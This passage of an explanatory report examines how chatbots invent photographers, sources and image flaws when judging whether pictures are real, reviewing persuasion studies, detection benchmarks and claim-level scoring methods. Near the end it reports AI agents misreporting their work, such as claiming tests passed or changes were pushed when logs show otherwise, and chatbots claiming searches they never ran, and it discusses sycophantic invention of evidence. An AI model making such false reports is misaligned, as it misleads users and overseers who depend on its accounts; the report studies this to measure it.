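When chatbots call authentic photographs fake, the error doesn't show which belief they attributed to the user, or whether they attributed any. If models took "Is this real?" as a sign that the user hoped for a yes, they should rarely have rejected the Tow Center's press photographs, let alone invented failed searches to justify it. But they could also have taken the question as a sign of suspicion, in which case calling the pictures fake would be the sycophantic answer.

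Sycophancy could contribute in both kinds of case. A chatbot that invents a photographer in 30 per cent of answers to neutral questions might do so in 30 or 60 per cent of answers to believers, and we can't find out which by testing only neutral questions.

The 312 replies that Grok posted under the video of the wrecked airport could provide a rough comparison, because they all concern the same video and the people who tagged Grok presumably differed in what they seemed to believe. Someone could sort those people's messages by the belief they suggest and count the invented details in Grok's replies, separately for each verdict. The comparison would have to account for timing, because Grok's answers changed after other users attached a correction to the post.

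## Whether false detail persuades readers

An answer that wrongly calls a picture real is misleading whether or not it names a photographer. If an invented name had no effect on what people believed, counting wrong verdicts would measure most of the harm. Scoring invented evidence separately matters more if that evidence makes a wrong verdict more convincing.

### Labels with and without explanations

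Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested this with news headlines. In the United States, 589 people each rated 20 true and false headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. One group saw only a label, such as "This is true", while the other also saw a reason. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the group sizes as 289 and 300.

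The researchers produced the wrong explanations by having GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation supported the claim by describing a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

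The table gives the estimated effects on people's ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Wrong label alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The explanations increased the effect of the label by 42 to 45 per cent, so the wrong label alone accounts for most of the combined effect.

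Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than correct ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that people's first ratings already leaned toward the correct answer. Someone who first gives a false headline a 2 can move down only one point but up three.

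Wrong labels had more influence on people who trusted AI more, but trust didn't significantly increase the added effect of the explanations. A test of how well people resist their first, intuitive answer did not predict who would resist the AI's feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after a wrong explanation.

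The experiment varied whether people saw an explanation, not whether its details were invented, so true but misleading details might have been just as persuasive. The researchers also selected relevant, coherent explanations, which may have been more persuasive than GPT-3's usual output. The study did not ask participants to judge pictures.

### Support that would settle the question if it were true

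Some explanations were logically valid, meaning that the label had to be right if they were true. Others only seemed to support the label. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower after an invalid explanation than after a valid one, which is about as much as explanations added on average. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues found no significant difference.

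Invented details about a picture's origin are often valid in this sense. If Freek Vonk had recorded the anaconda clip on an expedition, the clip would be real. Grok cited true news reports for the video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, but they didn't establish whether the video was authentic. If the result for headlines carries over to pictures, an invented photographer should persuade readers more than accurate background reporting that doesn't prove the point.

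### Why detail convinces people

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because the longer version is true only when the shorter one is, but people often judge the detailed version more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent, but it was 3.1 per cent among students asked about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Detail can also make a witness more persuasive. Bell, in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, describes an experiment that he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989, in which mock jurors read conflicting testimony about a crime. When the defence witness said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", 47 per cent of the jurors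 voted to convict, compared with 6 per cent when the witness specified a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. This effect appeared only if the prosecution witness admitted not remembering the items, and four later studies found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a witness seemed. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had also found that detail affected witnesses' credibility in a civil case about a road accident.

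Bell suggests that jurors took the details as a sign that the witness also remembered the culprit's face well. A reader might similarly assume that a chatbot that names the photographer has found the original picture.

### Conversations full of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied the number of factual claims in much larger experiments. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and after the conversation.

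The researchers instructed the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Models told to use facts moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

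Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. The accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive models, training and instructions would produce conversations with about 22 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. An average conversation had about six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from roughly one to between six and seven.

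The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a cause of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. The model did not become significantly more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, however, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

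So falsehood itself doesn't seem to give a model an advantage, but a model that runs out of true details can still benefit from inventing some if readers don't recognise and discount them.

These results concern political opinions, not judgements about whether a picture is real. The models' messages were also meant to persuade, whereas a user who asks about a picture usually wants an answer. The experiments support the general idea that people find a large number of apparent facts convincing, but the figure of 0.3 points per claim can't be applied to a false detail such as an invented photographer.

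### When the source of the error matters

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a simulation to compare a sycophantic chatbot, which invents evidence for what the user already believes, with one that invents evidence at random.

The simulated user starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she tells the chatbot an opinion and receives a piece of evidence. The more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

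Genuine evidence points to the truth 60 per cent of the time. In a share π of its replies, the sycophantic chatbot ignores the facts and gives evidence for whatever the user has just said. The other chatbot gives random evidence in the same share of replies. Both otherwise report genuine evidence. If *p* is the user's current probability for the truth, the chance that the next reply points to the truth is

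sycophantic chatbot: 0.6 × (1 − π) + π × *p*

random chatbot: 0.6 × (1 − π) + π × 0.5

While the user is undecided, *p* is 0.5 and the two chatbots are equally misleading. If π is 0.8 and a few misleading replies have lowered *p* to 0.2, the random chatbot still points to the truth 52 per cent of the time, so its errors tend to cancel out. The sycophantic chatbot does so only 28 per cent of the time and is likely to lead the user further astray. Each misleading reply multiplies the odds she gives the false belief by 1.5, so a user who starts undecided becomes more than 99 per cent sure of it once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12.

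Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted how many users reached that level of certainty. The random chatbot misled some users, but the sycophantic one misled more at every value of π above zero. When all its replies were sycophantic, it misled half of the users.

Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did better, because they could notice that its evidence kept matching their own opinions. When π was 0.8 or higher, the random chatbot misled these informed users more often than the sycophantic one did, because the random chatbot's errors didn't consistently match their opinions.

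In another version, the sycophantic chatbot could report only genuine evidence but chose the evidence that suited the user. It still misled some people, so removing invented details would not remove all the harm of sycophancy.

The simulation suggests that the source of a false detail matters little when an undecided person asks one question about a picture, but matters more in a long conversation, where sycophantic errors build on each other. Neither simulated chatbot repeats the same error regardless of what the user believes. Grok did this when it kept placing photographs from Gaza in Yemen, and errors like that would not cancel out either.

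### Readers who check

Invented details can also help readers catch an error. A reader who searches for the supposed outlet "Sora News" could find that it doesn't exist, whereas a bare "yes, this is real" contains nothing to look up. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), chatbot users named made-up references among the mistakes that had led them to check answers.

People say they check fairly often. In that survey, 68 per cent said they always verify factual content. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 per cent said high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check. Observed rates are lower in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which tracked how people used the references in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT's users checked the most, but they hovered over references only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about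 12 per cent.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found even less checking. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers took the links at random from other participants' questions. They counted hovering over a citation, which revealed its web address, as a check.

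Citations raised trust, although random ones raised it less than relevant ones. People checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10 per cent. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may therefore have removed the trust gained from a random citation, though people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to check. Even after checking, people didn't much distrust answers with irrelevant citations, perhaps because the answers themselves were often right.

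In an experiment with 4,927 people in the United States, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links increased people's trust in AI search results and their willingness to share them, even when the links were broken or made up. People who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly found that people who trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer against other sources. Made-up references may therefore make readers less likely to check an answer and discover that its references are false.

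A rough calculation shows how much checking would be needed to offset the extra persuasion. Let *b* be the effect of a bare wrong label, *e* the further effect of an explanation, and *c* the share of readers who discover that the explanation is false and then ignore the answer completely. The explanation does less harm than the bare label only if

(1 − *c*) × (*b* + *e*) < *b*, or *c* > *e*/(*b* + *e*)

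Given the effects Danry and colleagues measured, *c* would have to be above about 30 per cent for both true and false headlines. Ding and colleagues' participants checked only about 10 per cent of answers, and some of those checks presumably revealed nothing wrong. The comparison is approximate because it combines different experiments, and some of Danry and colleagues' participants may already have recognised and discounted false explanations.

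The calculation also leaves out readers who warn others. On X, one person who checks can help write a correcting note that thousands see, as happened with the airport video. This works best when the invented detail is easy to disprove. Freek Vonk's supposed role was not, and an Indian news site repeated it as fact.

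## Benchmarks that grade verdict and explanation separately

Researchers who study how to detect AI-generated images have started to ask models whether a picture is real or fake and why, then score both the verdict and the explanation. They look for explanations that identify flaws left by the software that made the picture, such as a sixth finger, a missing shadow or garbled lettering.

### Counting the flaws a model names

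*TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains fake images, videos and voice recordings of people, made with 51 generators, and pairs about 5,000 of these fakes with authentic counterparts. The fakes cover 16 techniques, from face swaps to cloned voices. At least three annotators compared each fake with its counterpart and marked its flaws on a fixed list, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

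The benchmark has three parts. "Perception" measures how well a model finds the flaws, for instance when the researchers tell it an item is fake and ask it to describe the flaws. "Detection" measures how often it tells real items from fake ones. "Hallucination" measures how often it describes flaws that are not there.

To score a written explanation, the researchers have a second language model convert it into a list of flaw types. Let *R* be the set of flaws the model named and *Y* the set the annotators found. Then

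Cover = |*R* ∩ *Y*| / |*Y*|

CHAIR = 1 − |*R* ∩ *Y*| / |*R*|

Cover is the share of the flaws found by the annotators that the model also mentioned, and CHAIR is the share of the flaws mentioned by the model that the annotators did not find. If the annotators found four flaws and the model mentioned five, including two of those four, Cover is 50 per cent and CHAIR is 60 per cent.

The table shows results for images. The verdicts come from a task in which the models had to classify each image as real or fake, and the other two columns come from a task in which they were told it was fake.

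| Model | Correct verdicts | Cover | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 55% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 69% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 44% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52% | 42% | 53% |

InternVL had the lowest CHAIR score of the models tested, although it got only about half of its verdicts right. Claude found the most real flaws but also named many unsupported ones, and its answers were about twice as long as the other models'. For each of these five models, more than 90 per cent of explanations included at least one unsupported flaw.

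Across 22 models, the correlation between CHAIR and detection accuracy was about −0.6, so models that invented more flaws tended to give worse verdicts. But the two measures share only about 36 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). Jiang-Lin and colleagues conclude that hallucination can disrupt a model's decision, though the correlation would also arise if weak models did badly at both tasks.

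Verdict and explanation scores diverged most in audio. SALMONN-7B got the most verdicts right, 57 per cent, but its explanations covered only 5 per cent of the flaws and had a CHAIR of 92 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49 per cent of verdicts right, but its explanations covered 55 per cent of the flaws and had a CHAIR of 21 per cent.

Part of that difference may come from the scoring rules. An answer gets a CHAIR of 100 per cent if it calls a fake real or if its explanation names no recognisable flaw. On images, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 39 per cent of verdicts right, with a Cover of zero and a CHAIR of 100 per cent. It probably called nearly every image real, which doesn't require inventing any flaws. The rule about wrong verdicts doesn't affect the table's last column, but the rule about explanations with no recognisable flaw does.

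### A separate score for specificity

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Before Reasoning*, introduced ExplainFake-Bench, which grades answers on five dimensions:

- correctness, meaning whether the verdict is right
- specificity, meaning the use of concrete, identifiable details
- logical consistency
- factual accuracy, meaning whether the explanation fits what the image shows
- instruction following

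Scoring specificity separately from factual accuracy is useful for studying confabulation, because an answer full of invented details should score high on specificity and low on accuracy. A vague answer should score low on specificity and high on accuracy, or at least contain few false claims.

FakeVLM, a model specialised in detecting fakes, scored much higher on its verdicts than on its explanations. It scored 4.09 for correctness, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.87, but only 1.69 for specificity and 2.34 for factual accuracy. Gemini scored 4.03 on both of those measures. FakeVLM seems to have learned a template for its answers as well as how to detect fakes. When the researchers asked it only to describe a picture, it still wrote about whether the picture was fake.

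No model scored high on specificity but low on factual accuracy, and the two scores were never more than about 0.7 points apart. Perhaps these models rarely give precise but false details, but the scoring could also hide such answers. GPT-4o did all the grading, and a wrong verdict carried a significant penalty across the ratings, which would lower both scores together. To find confidently invented details, a researcher would need scores for individual answers, preferably without the penalty.

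### Flaws in every picture

Real photographs offer a simple check on explanations, because any sign of AI generation that a model describes in one is false. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents X-AIGD, a benchmark that pairs real photographs with fakes from 13 generators. On more than 3,000 of the fakes, annotators outlined the flaws and sorted them into seven types, from odd textures to violations of physics.

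One of the models they tested, LEGION, marks flaws on an image and describes them. It reported at least one flaw in every image it received, including the real ones. In some cases it described hands that did not exist or called legible lettering distorted. Its developers had trained it only on fakes, so it had never seen an image for which the right answer was "no flaws". Ahmed and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why models describe missing images.

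LEGION was designed to explain flaws, not to decide whether an image is real, so its task assumes that there are flaws to find. FakeVLM does give verdicts, and it correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the fakes but only 43.7 per cent of the real photographs. Part of its high correctness score on ExplainFake-Bench may therefore come from a tendency to answer "fake". Its explanations were often too vague to check. For two different fakes, a woman at a coffee bar and a boat by a lake, it referred to "underlying characteristic inconsistencies" without naming any. Such an explanation is useless, but it contains no specific claim that a fact-checker could mark as false.

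General-purpose models also struggled to say which flaws were present. Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o and four open models about each type of flaw. GPT-4o was excellent at spotting garbled letters and symbols, but did worse than random guessing on four of the seven types. This casts doubt on ExplainFake-Bench's factual accuracy scores, because GPT-4o can hardly verify claims about textures or shadows that it can't assess itself.

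By contrast, a smaller audit found no hallucinated flaws. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) collected explanations from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, for five real faces and five generated ones. One researcher read 48 answers from each model, and the only errors recorded were wrong verdicts. GPT-5.2 gave a correct verdict with reasonable support in 45 of its 48 answers.

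Model progress can't fully explain the contrast with TriDF, since GPT-4o also had no recorded hallucinations and is older than the GPT-5 that TriDF tested. The standards differed, as the auditor counted an explanation as a hallucination only if the verdict was correct and the evidence for it was not, which excluded inventions behind the 81 wrong verdicts. The auditor also judged whether explanations were reasonable, while TriDF treats any flaw that most annotators did not tick as unsupported, even if one annotator noticed it. The true rate of invention probably lies between the two results.

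### Whether the detail mattered

Suppose a model calls a picture fake and points to a garbled street sign. Anyone can look and see whether the sign is garbled, but finding out whether the model relied on it is much harder. If the verdict would have been the same without the sign, the model has given a true detail that played no part in its decision. Cox and colleagues' table of premises and conclusions covers the truth of a detail and the logic of an argument, but not whether the model relied on the detail.

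"It's fake because the sign is garbled" contains two claims, one about the picture and an implied one about how the model reached its verdict.

X-AIGD provides evidence that the flaws a model marks in an image are not necessarily the reasons for its verdict. Xiao and colleagues trained a model to judge images and mark their flaws at the same time. It learned to mark some kinds of flaw fairly well, but its verdicts were about as accurate as those of a model trained only to judge (89.1 against 89.3 per cent). Maps of the areas that influenced its verdicts also included background regions where it had marked nothing.

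Such maps are indirect evidence. A stronger test is to remove the supposed evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *EviDet*, using a detector that divides an image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and scores how strongly each one supports the verdict "fake". They suppressed the numbers the detector had computed for certain patches instead of blanking out the pixels, which could have created new signs of manipulation.

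Keeping only the highest-scoring patches lowered the detector's probability that the image was fake by 6.5 percentage points on average, while removing those patches lowered it by 78.8 points. Removing the same number of random patches lowered it by only 5.4 points, so the detector depended on the patches it had marked.

The detector did so partly because the researchers penalised it during training if removing the marked patches did not lower its confidence enough. The result shows that developers can build a detector with this property, but it does not show that ordinary chatbots have it.

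Salamon and colleagues tested whether Gemini recognises Google's images by SynthID, an invisible watermark. To disrupt the watermark, they passed images through another image generator at low strength. Gemini's accuracy was 10 per cent lower on the images that still had the watermark, so it evidently wasn't relying on SynthID. The researchers suggest that the watermark hides other flaws. But the test illustrates the difficulty with changing pixels, because the second generator may have added flaws of its own, which would also make the altered images easier to detect.

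### From marked patches to sentences

EviDet's masking test applies to regions of an image, not to sentences. A separate language model writes the explanation after the detector has reached its verdict, so the words can't have influenced the decision. The researchers try to tie the text to the evidence by having the language model calculate the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the map of marked patches and once with an empty map. In their experiments, each likely token *v* then gets the score

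*s*(*v*) = log *p*map(*v*) + [log *p*map(*v*) − log *p*empty(*v*)]

The part in brackets favours words that the map made more likely. Suppose the model gives "lighting" a probability of 30 per cent with or without the map, while "edited" rises from 5 to 20 per cent when the map is present. Ordinary decoding would favour "lighting". The new rule favours "edited", because the scores correspond to 0.3 for "lighting" and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.8 for "edited". This discourages stock phrases such as "inconsistent lighting", which a model can write about almost any picture.

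On TriDF's images, the method reduced CHAIR from 73 to 54 per cent and raised Cover from 25 to 39 per cent. The detector's accuracy stayed at 70.5 per cent because the method changed only the explanations, so a test of accuracy alone would not show the reduction in invented support. 84 per cent of the answers still counted as containing a hallucination.

The masking test can't show that the written explanation gives the right reason for the verdict. A marked patch might influence the verdict through a faint pattern in its pixels, while the explanation describes an unnatural edge in the same place.

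### AI judges compared with people

Grading thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such judges agree with people. They collected verdicts and explanations from seven models for 500 photographs and 500 generated images, and formed about 3,000 triplets, each with one image and two competing answers. Human annotators chose the better answer, or marked the two as equally good or both bad, using a rubric that included invented details, missed flaws, logic and relevance.

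The annotators' preferences differed sharply from verdict accuracy. The last column leaves out ties and pairs in which both answers were bad.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 33% |
| o3 | 89% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72% | 21% |

GPT-4o gave the most accurate verdicts but lost two-thirds of its comparisons. Both Gemini models also beat explanations written by people, which Yang and colleagues attribute to Gemini's longer and more comprehensive answers. They had told annotators not to reward length for its own sake, and consider Gemini's detailed answers usually better. Still, favoring detail in grading is risky when the details may be invented.

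The same seven models then served as judges. When the annotators picked a winner, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 88.8 per cent of the time. In a separate check on 100 triplets, two people agreed 98.3 per cent of the time when both picked a winner.

When all four options count, the two people agreed on only 68.0 per cent of the triplets, while the best AI judge matched the annotators on 68.9 per cent. People rarely disagreed about which answer was better, but they often disagreed about whether either was good enough. A benchmark that counts invented details depends on this second, harder kind of judgement, because it requires deciding whether each detail is acceptable.

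Agreement with people also doesn't prove that an AI judge checked the image. In comparisons involving Gemini 2.5 Pro that had a clear winner, a judge that always chose Gemini's answer would have been right 94 per cent of the time. The judges didn't see the models' names, but they could have favoured Gemini's long, structured style. A better test would give a judge two copies of the same explanation, one with a false detail added, and check whether the judge prefers the unaltered one.

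### Claims that the picture cannot settle

The four benchmarks and EviDet all focus on what is visible in a picture or, in TriDF's case, audible in a recording. None of them checks claims about anything outside the picture or recording, such as who took the picture, where it was taken, or which outlet published it.

A model might answer, "This is fake, because the left hand is distorted, and a photographer named John Smith made it in Moscow." If the hand really is distorted, TriDF's conversion step records a correct flaw and drops the photographer's name, because its list has no entry for names. On ExplainFake-Bench, the name might improve the specificity score, and it wouldn't clearly contradict anything in the image. X-AIGD's outlines and EviDet's patches cannot record a photographer's name. The rubric that Yang and colleagues used mentions hallucination in general, but the annotators'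 task did not include looking anything up.

The news cases include both visible and external claims. Grok's statement that lettering in the airport video read "Gaza" was a visible claim, and anyone who looked at the picture could see that it was false. Checking ChatGPT's statement that the Glasgow fire video matched footage from an Israeli broadcaster required information from outside the video.

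External claims matter most when a model calls a picture real. One impossible hand can be enough to show that a picture is fake, but natural shadows and well-formed fingers don't prove that it is authentic, since a good fake has them too. A known photographer, a date and an original publication would be much better evidence, but these benchmarks ignore that kind of detail.

Tests of what an answer relies on would also have to change. Removing patches of the anaconda video could show whether Grok's verdict depended on the snake, but not whether Freek Vonk's name came from a search result. To test that, researchers would have to remove the caption or the search results and ask Grok again.

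## How to score invented names, places and sources

Graders need evidence from outside a picture to check who took it. Researchers who study long written answers have always had to check claims against outside sources. Graders can adapt these researchers' methods to score the support a chatbot gives for its verdict on a picture.

### Grading one claim at a time

*Claim-level scoring* means splitting an answer into single factual claims and grading each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it on biographies that three AI systems wrote about 183 people. One reason for splitting was that 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and marked every statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score for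 an answer is

supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

averaged over the answers in which the model did not decline. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent overall, and its score fell from 80 to 16 per cent as the people became more obscure.

SAFE, a method published in 2024 with a set of test prompts called LongFact, replaced the annotators with a language model and Wikipedia with web search. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts the claims, runs a series of five Google searches for each one, and decides whether the results support it. LongFact is now too easy to distinguish between the best models because it covers well-documented topics. OpenAI's GPT-5 models got only about 1 per cent of claims wrong even without web access.

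SAFE also uses only the short excerpts that a search engine displays, so it can miss evidence further down a page or accept a claim because an excerpt sounds similar. Fan and colleagues therefore built a judge that opens the cited documents. They asked models to answer difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and to cite sources. Except in programming, the judge checked whether each claim's reference was correct and whether it supported the claim. The table shows how often claims failed these checks on the research questions.

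| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

The two checks roughly correspond to fabricated and misattached details. Web search removed most of the wrong references but fewer of the false connections between a source and a claim. Subtracting the first column from the last shows that, with search, about 88 per cent of GPT-5.2's failed claims and 76 per cent of Opus 4.5's cited a correct reference, so a grader who only looked up the references would have passed those claims.

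### Giving credit for "I don't know"

FActScore ignores answers in which a model declines, so it can't show whether declining was the right choice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, included that choice in the score. Their benchmark has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, and the prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score is

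index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Each error cancels out one correct answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 per cent confident. The researchers also report a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not get right.

At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent each. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 per cent, which works out to an index of about −10. Grok 4's rate was 64 per cent, which gave it an index near zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8, although it answered only 36 per cent of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

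Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The difference implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions incorrectly, more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. So when it lacks the answer, which is seldom, it still guesses wrongly more often than not. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

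Under this kind of scoring, a chatbot that always replied "I can't tell" would have beaten Grok in NewsGuard's test of fake videos. But AA-Omniscience requires a single short answer without supporting details, so it can't detect when a chatbot invents a photographer to support a correct verdict.

### A scoring procedure

Combining these ideas gives a procedure for answers about pictures:

1. Record the verdict as real, fake or abstention.
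2. Split the rest of the answer into single claims, and pick out the specifics and the process claims.
3. Label each specific as correct, misattached, fabricated or unverifiable.
4. Compare each process claim with the log of the tools that the model used.

In the second step, each claim has to stay connected to the picture. Suppose a chatbot writes that Professor Freek Vonk, a Dutch biologist, recorded the anaconda clip on an expedition in 2024. A careless split produces five claims: Vonk is a professor, he is a Dutch biologist, he recorded the clip, it was recorded on an expedition, and it was recorded in 2024. The first two are true, so the answer scores 40 per cent, although everything it says about the clip is false. Only the last three should count, because the first two don't support the verdict.

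The labels in the third step depend on whether the thing exists and whether it has the stated connection to the picture.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The detail is true of this picture | Perplexity placing the flood photograph in Valencia |
| Misattached | The person, place or event is real but unconnected to the picture | Freek Vonk as the man who recorded the anaconda clip |
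| Fabricated | The thing does not exist | "Sora News" |
| Unverifiable | Graders can't establish whether the detail is true | The name of a bystander who supposedly filmed an uncredited clip |

Scorers need a convention for wrong dates, because even a wrong date is a real date. Counting wrong dates as misattached keeps the "fabricated" label for things that a search could show don't exist.

Graders also need a rule for hedged details. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it "could have been" either of two philosophers. The instructions count this as not attempted. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, has a stricter rule, under which "likely" doesn't excuse a wrong answer. A confabulated specific is a detail presented as fact, so a clearly hedged name shouldn't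 count as one. Graders should still record hedged errors separately, since readers may overlook the hedge.

*MISHAP-Bench* also doesn't count a wrong fact as an error if the model adds it while rejecting a false claim in the question. Under that rule, the quotation that Grok added to its correct answer about Zohran Mamdani would not count as an error. A study of invented support has to label such details whether or not the model's overall verdict is correct.

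### Checking process claims against the log

When a chatbot claims to have run a reverse image search, a record of its tool calls can show whether it did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) made this kind of comparison for AI agents that write software, checking their final reports against their logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reading and text searches. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no command that did so.

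An AI judge accepted far too many such claims. In a sample of 99, it marked 67 per cent as supported by the log, while a person reading the same logs marked only 36 per cent as supported. Fixed rules may work better for image searches, because a chatbot has few tools that could perform one, and a program can check whether the log contains a call to any of them before the answer.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, also has a judge compare the log with the report. In one task, an agent has to revoke access to an account but the revocation fails, so a report that the work is complete would be false. Scorers likewise need to check both whether a search ran and whether it returned what the chatbot claims, because a chatbot can run a search, find nothing and still report a match.

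Logs can be incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026) found that 37 of 412 tool calls sent by a model were missing from the record saved by SWE-agent, a program that lets models work on code. SWE-agent had discarded 21 because the model sent several calls at once, and rejected 14 because of an unsupported setting. If the model said it had attempted those calls, the statement would be true but would look invented when checked against the log. A claim to have completed them would still be false. Researchers should therefore keep their own copy of the traffic between the model and its tools.

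Scorers can also use the log to check whether a false detail came from a page the chatbot had retrieved. If the chatbot repeated an error from a news agency's caption, it had a reasonable basis for doing so, and the detail isn't a confabulated specific.

People who test a public chatbot usually have no log of what it did, so they can mark most of its claims about its process as unverifiable. But some of these claims are impossible given the input, such as Copilot's claim to have read a screenshot's camera metadata.

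### The measures

Graders can then calculate five figures:

- verdict accuracy = correct verdicts / all pictures
- specifics per answer = all specifics / all answers
- confabulated share = (misattached + fabricated) / all specifics
- chance of invention after a wrong verdict = wrong-verdict answers with at least one confabulated specific / all wrong-verdict answers
- chance of invention after a right verdict = right-verdict answers with at least one confabulated specific / all right-verdict answers

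Answers that abstain on the verdict form a separate group, because they can contain invented details too.

You can't tell from the share of false claims how many answers contain a false claim. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both figures for four models, along with the number of correct claims.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
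|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

If gpt-5-thinking's errors were independent across the seven or eight claims in each answer, about 29 per cent of its answers would contain at least one error. The figure in the chart is 4.8 per cent, partly because it includes only answers with a major error, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same answers.

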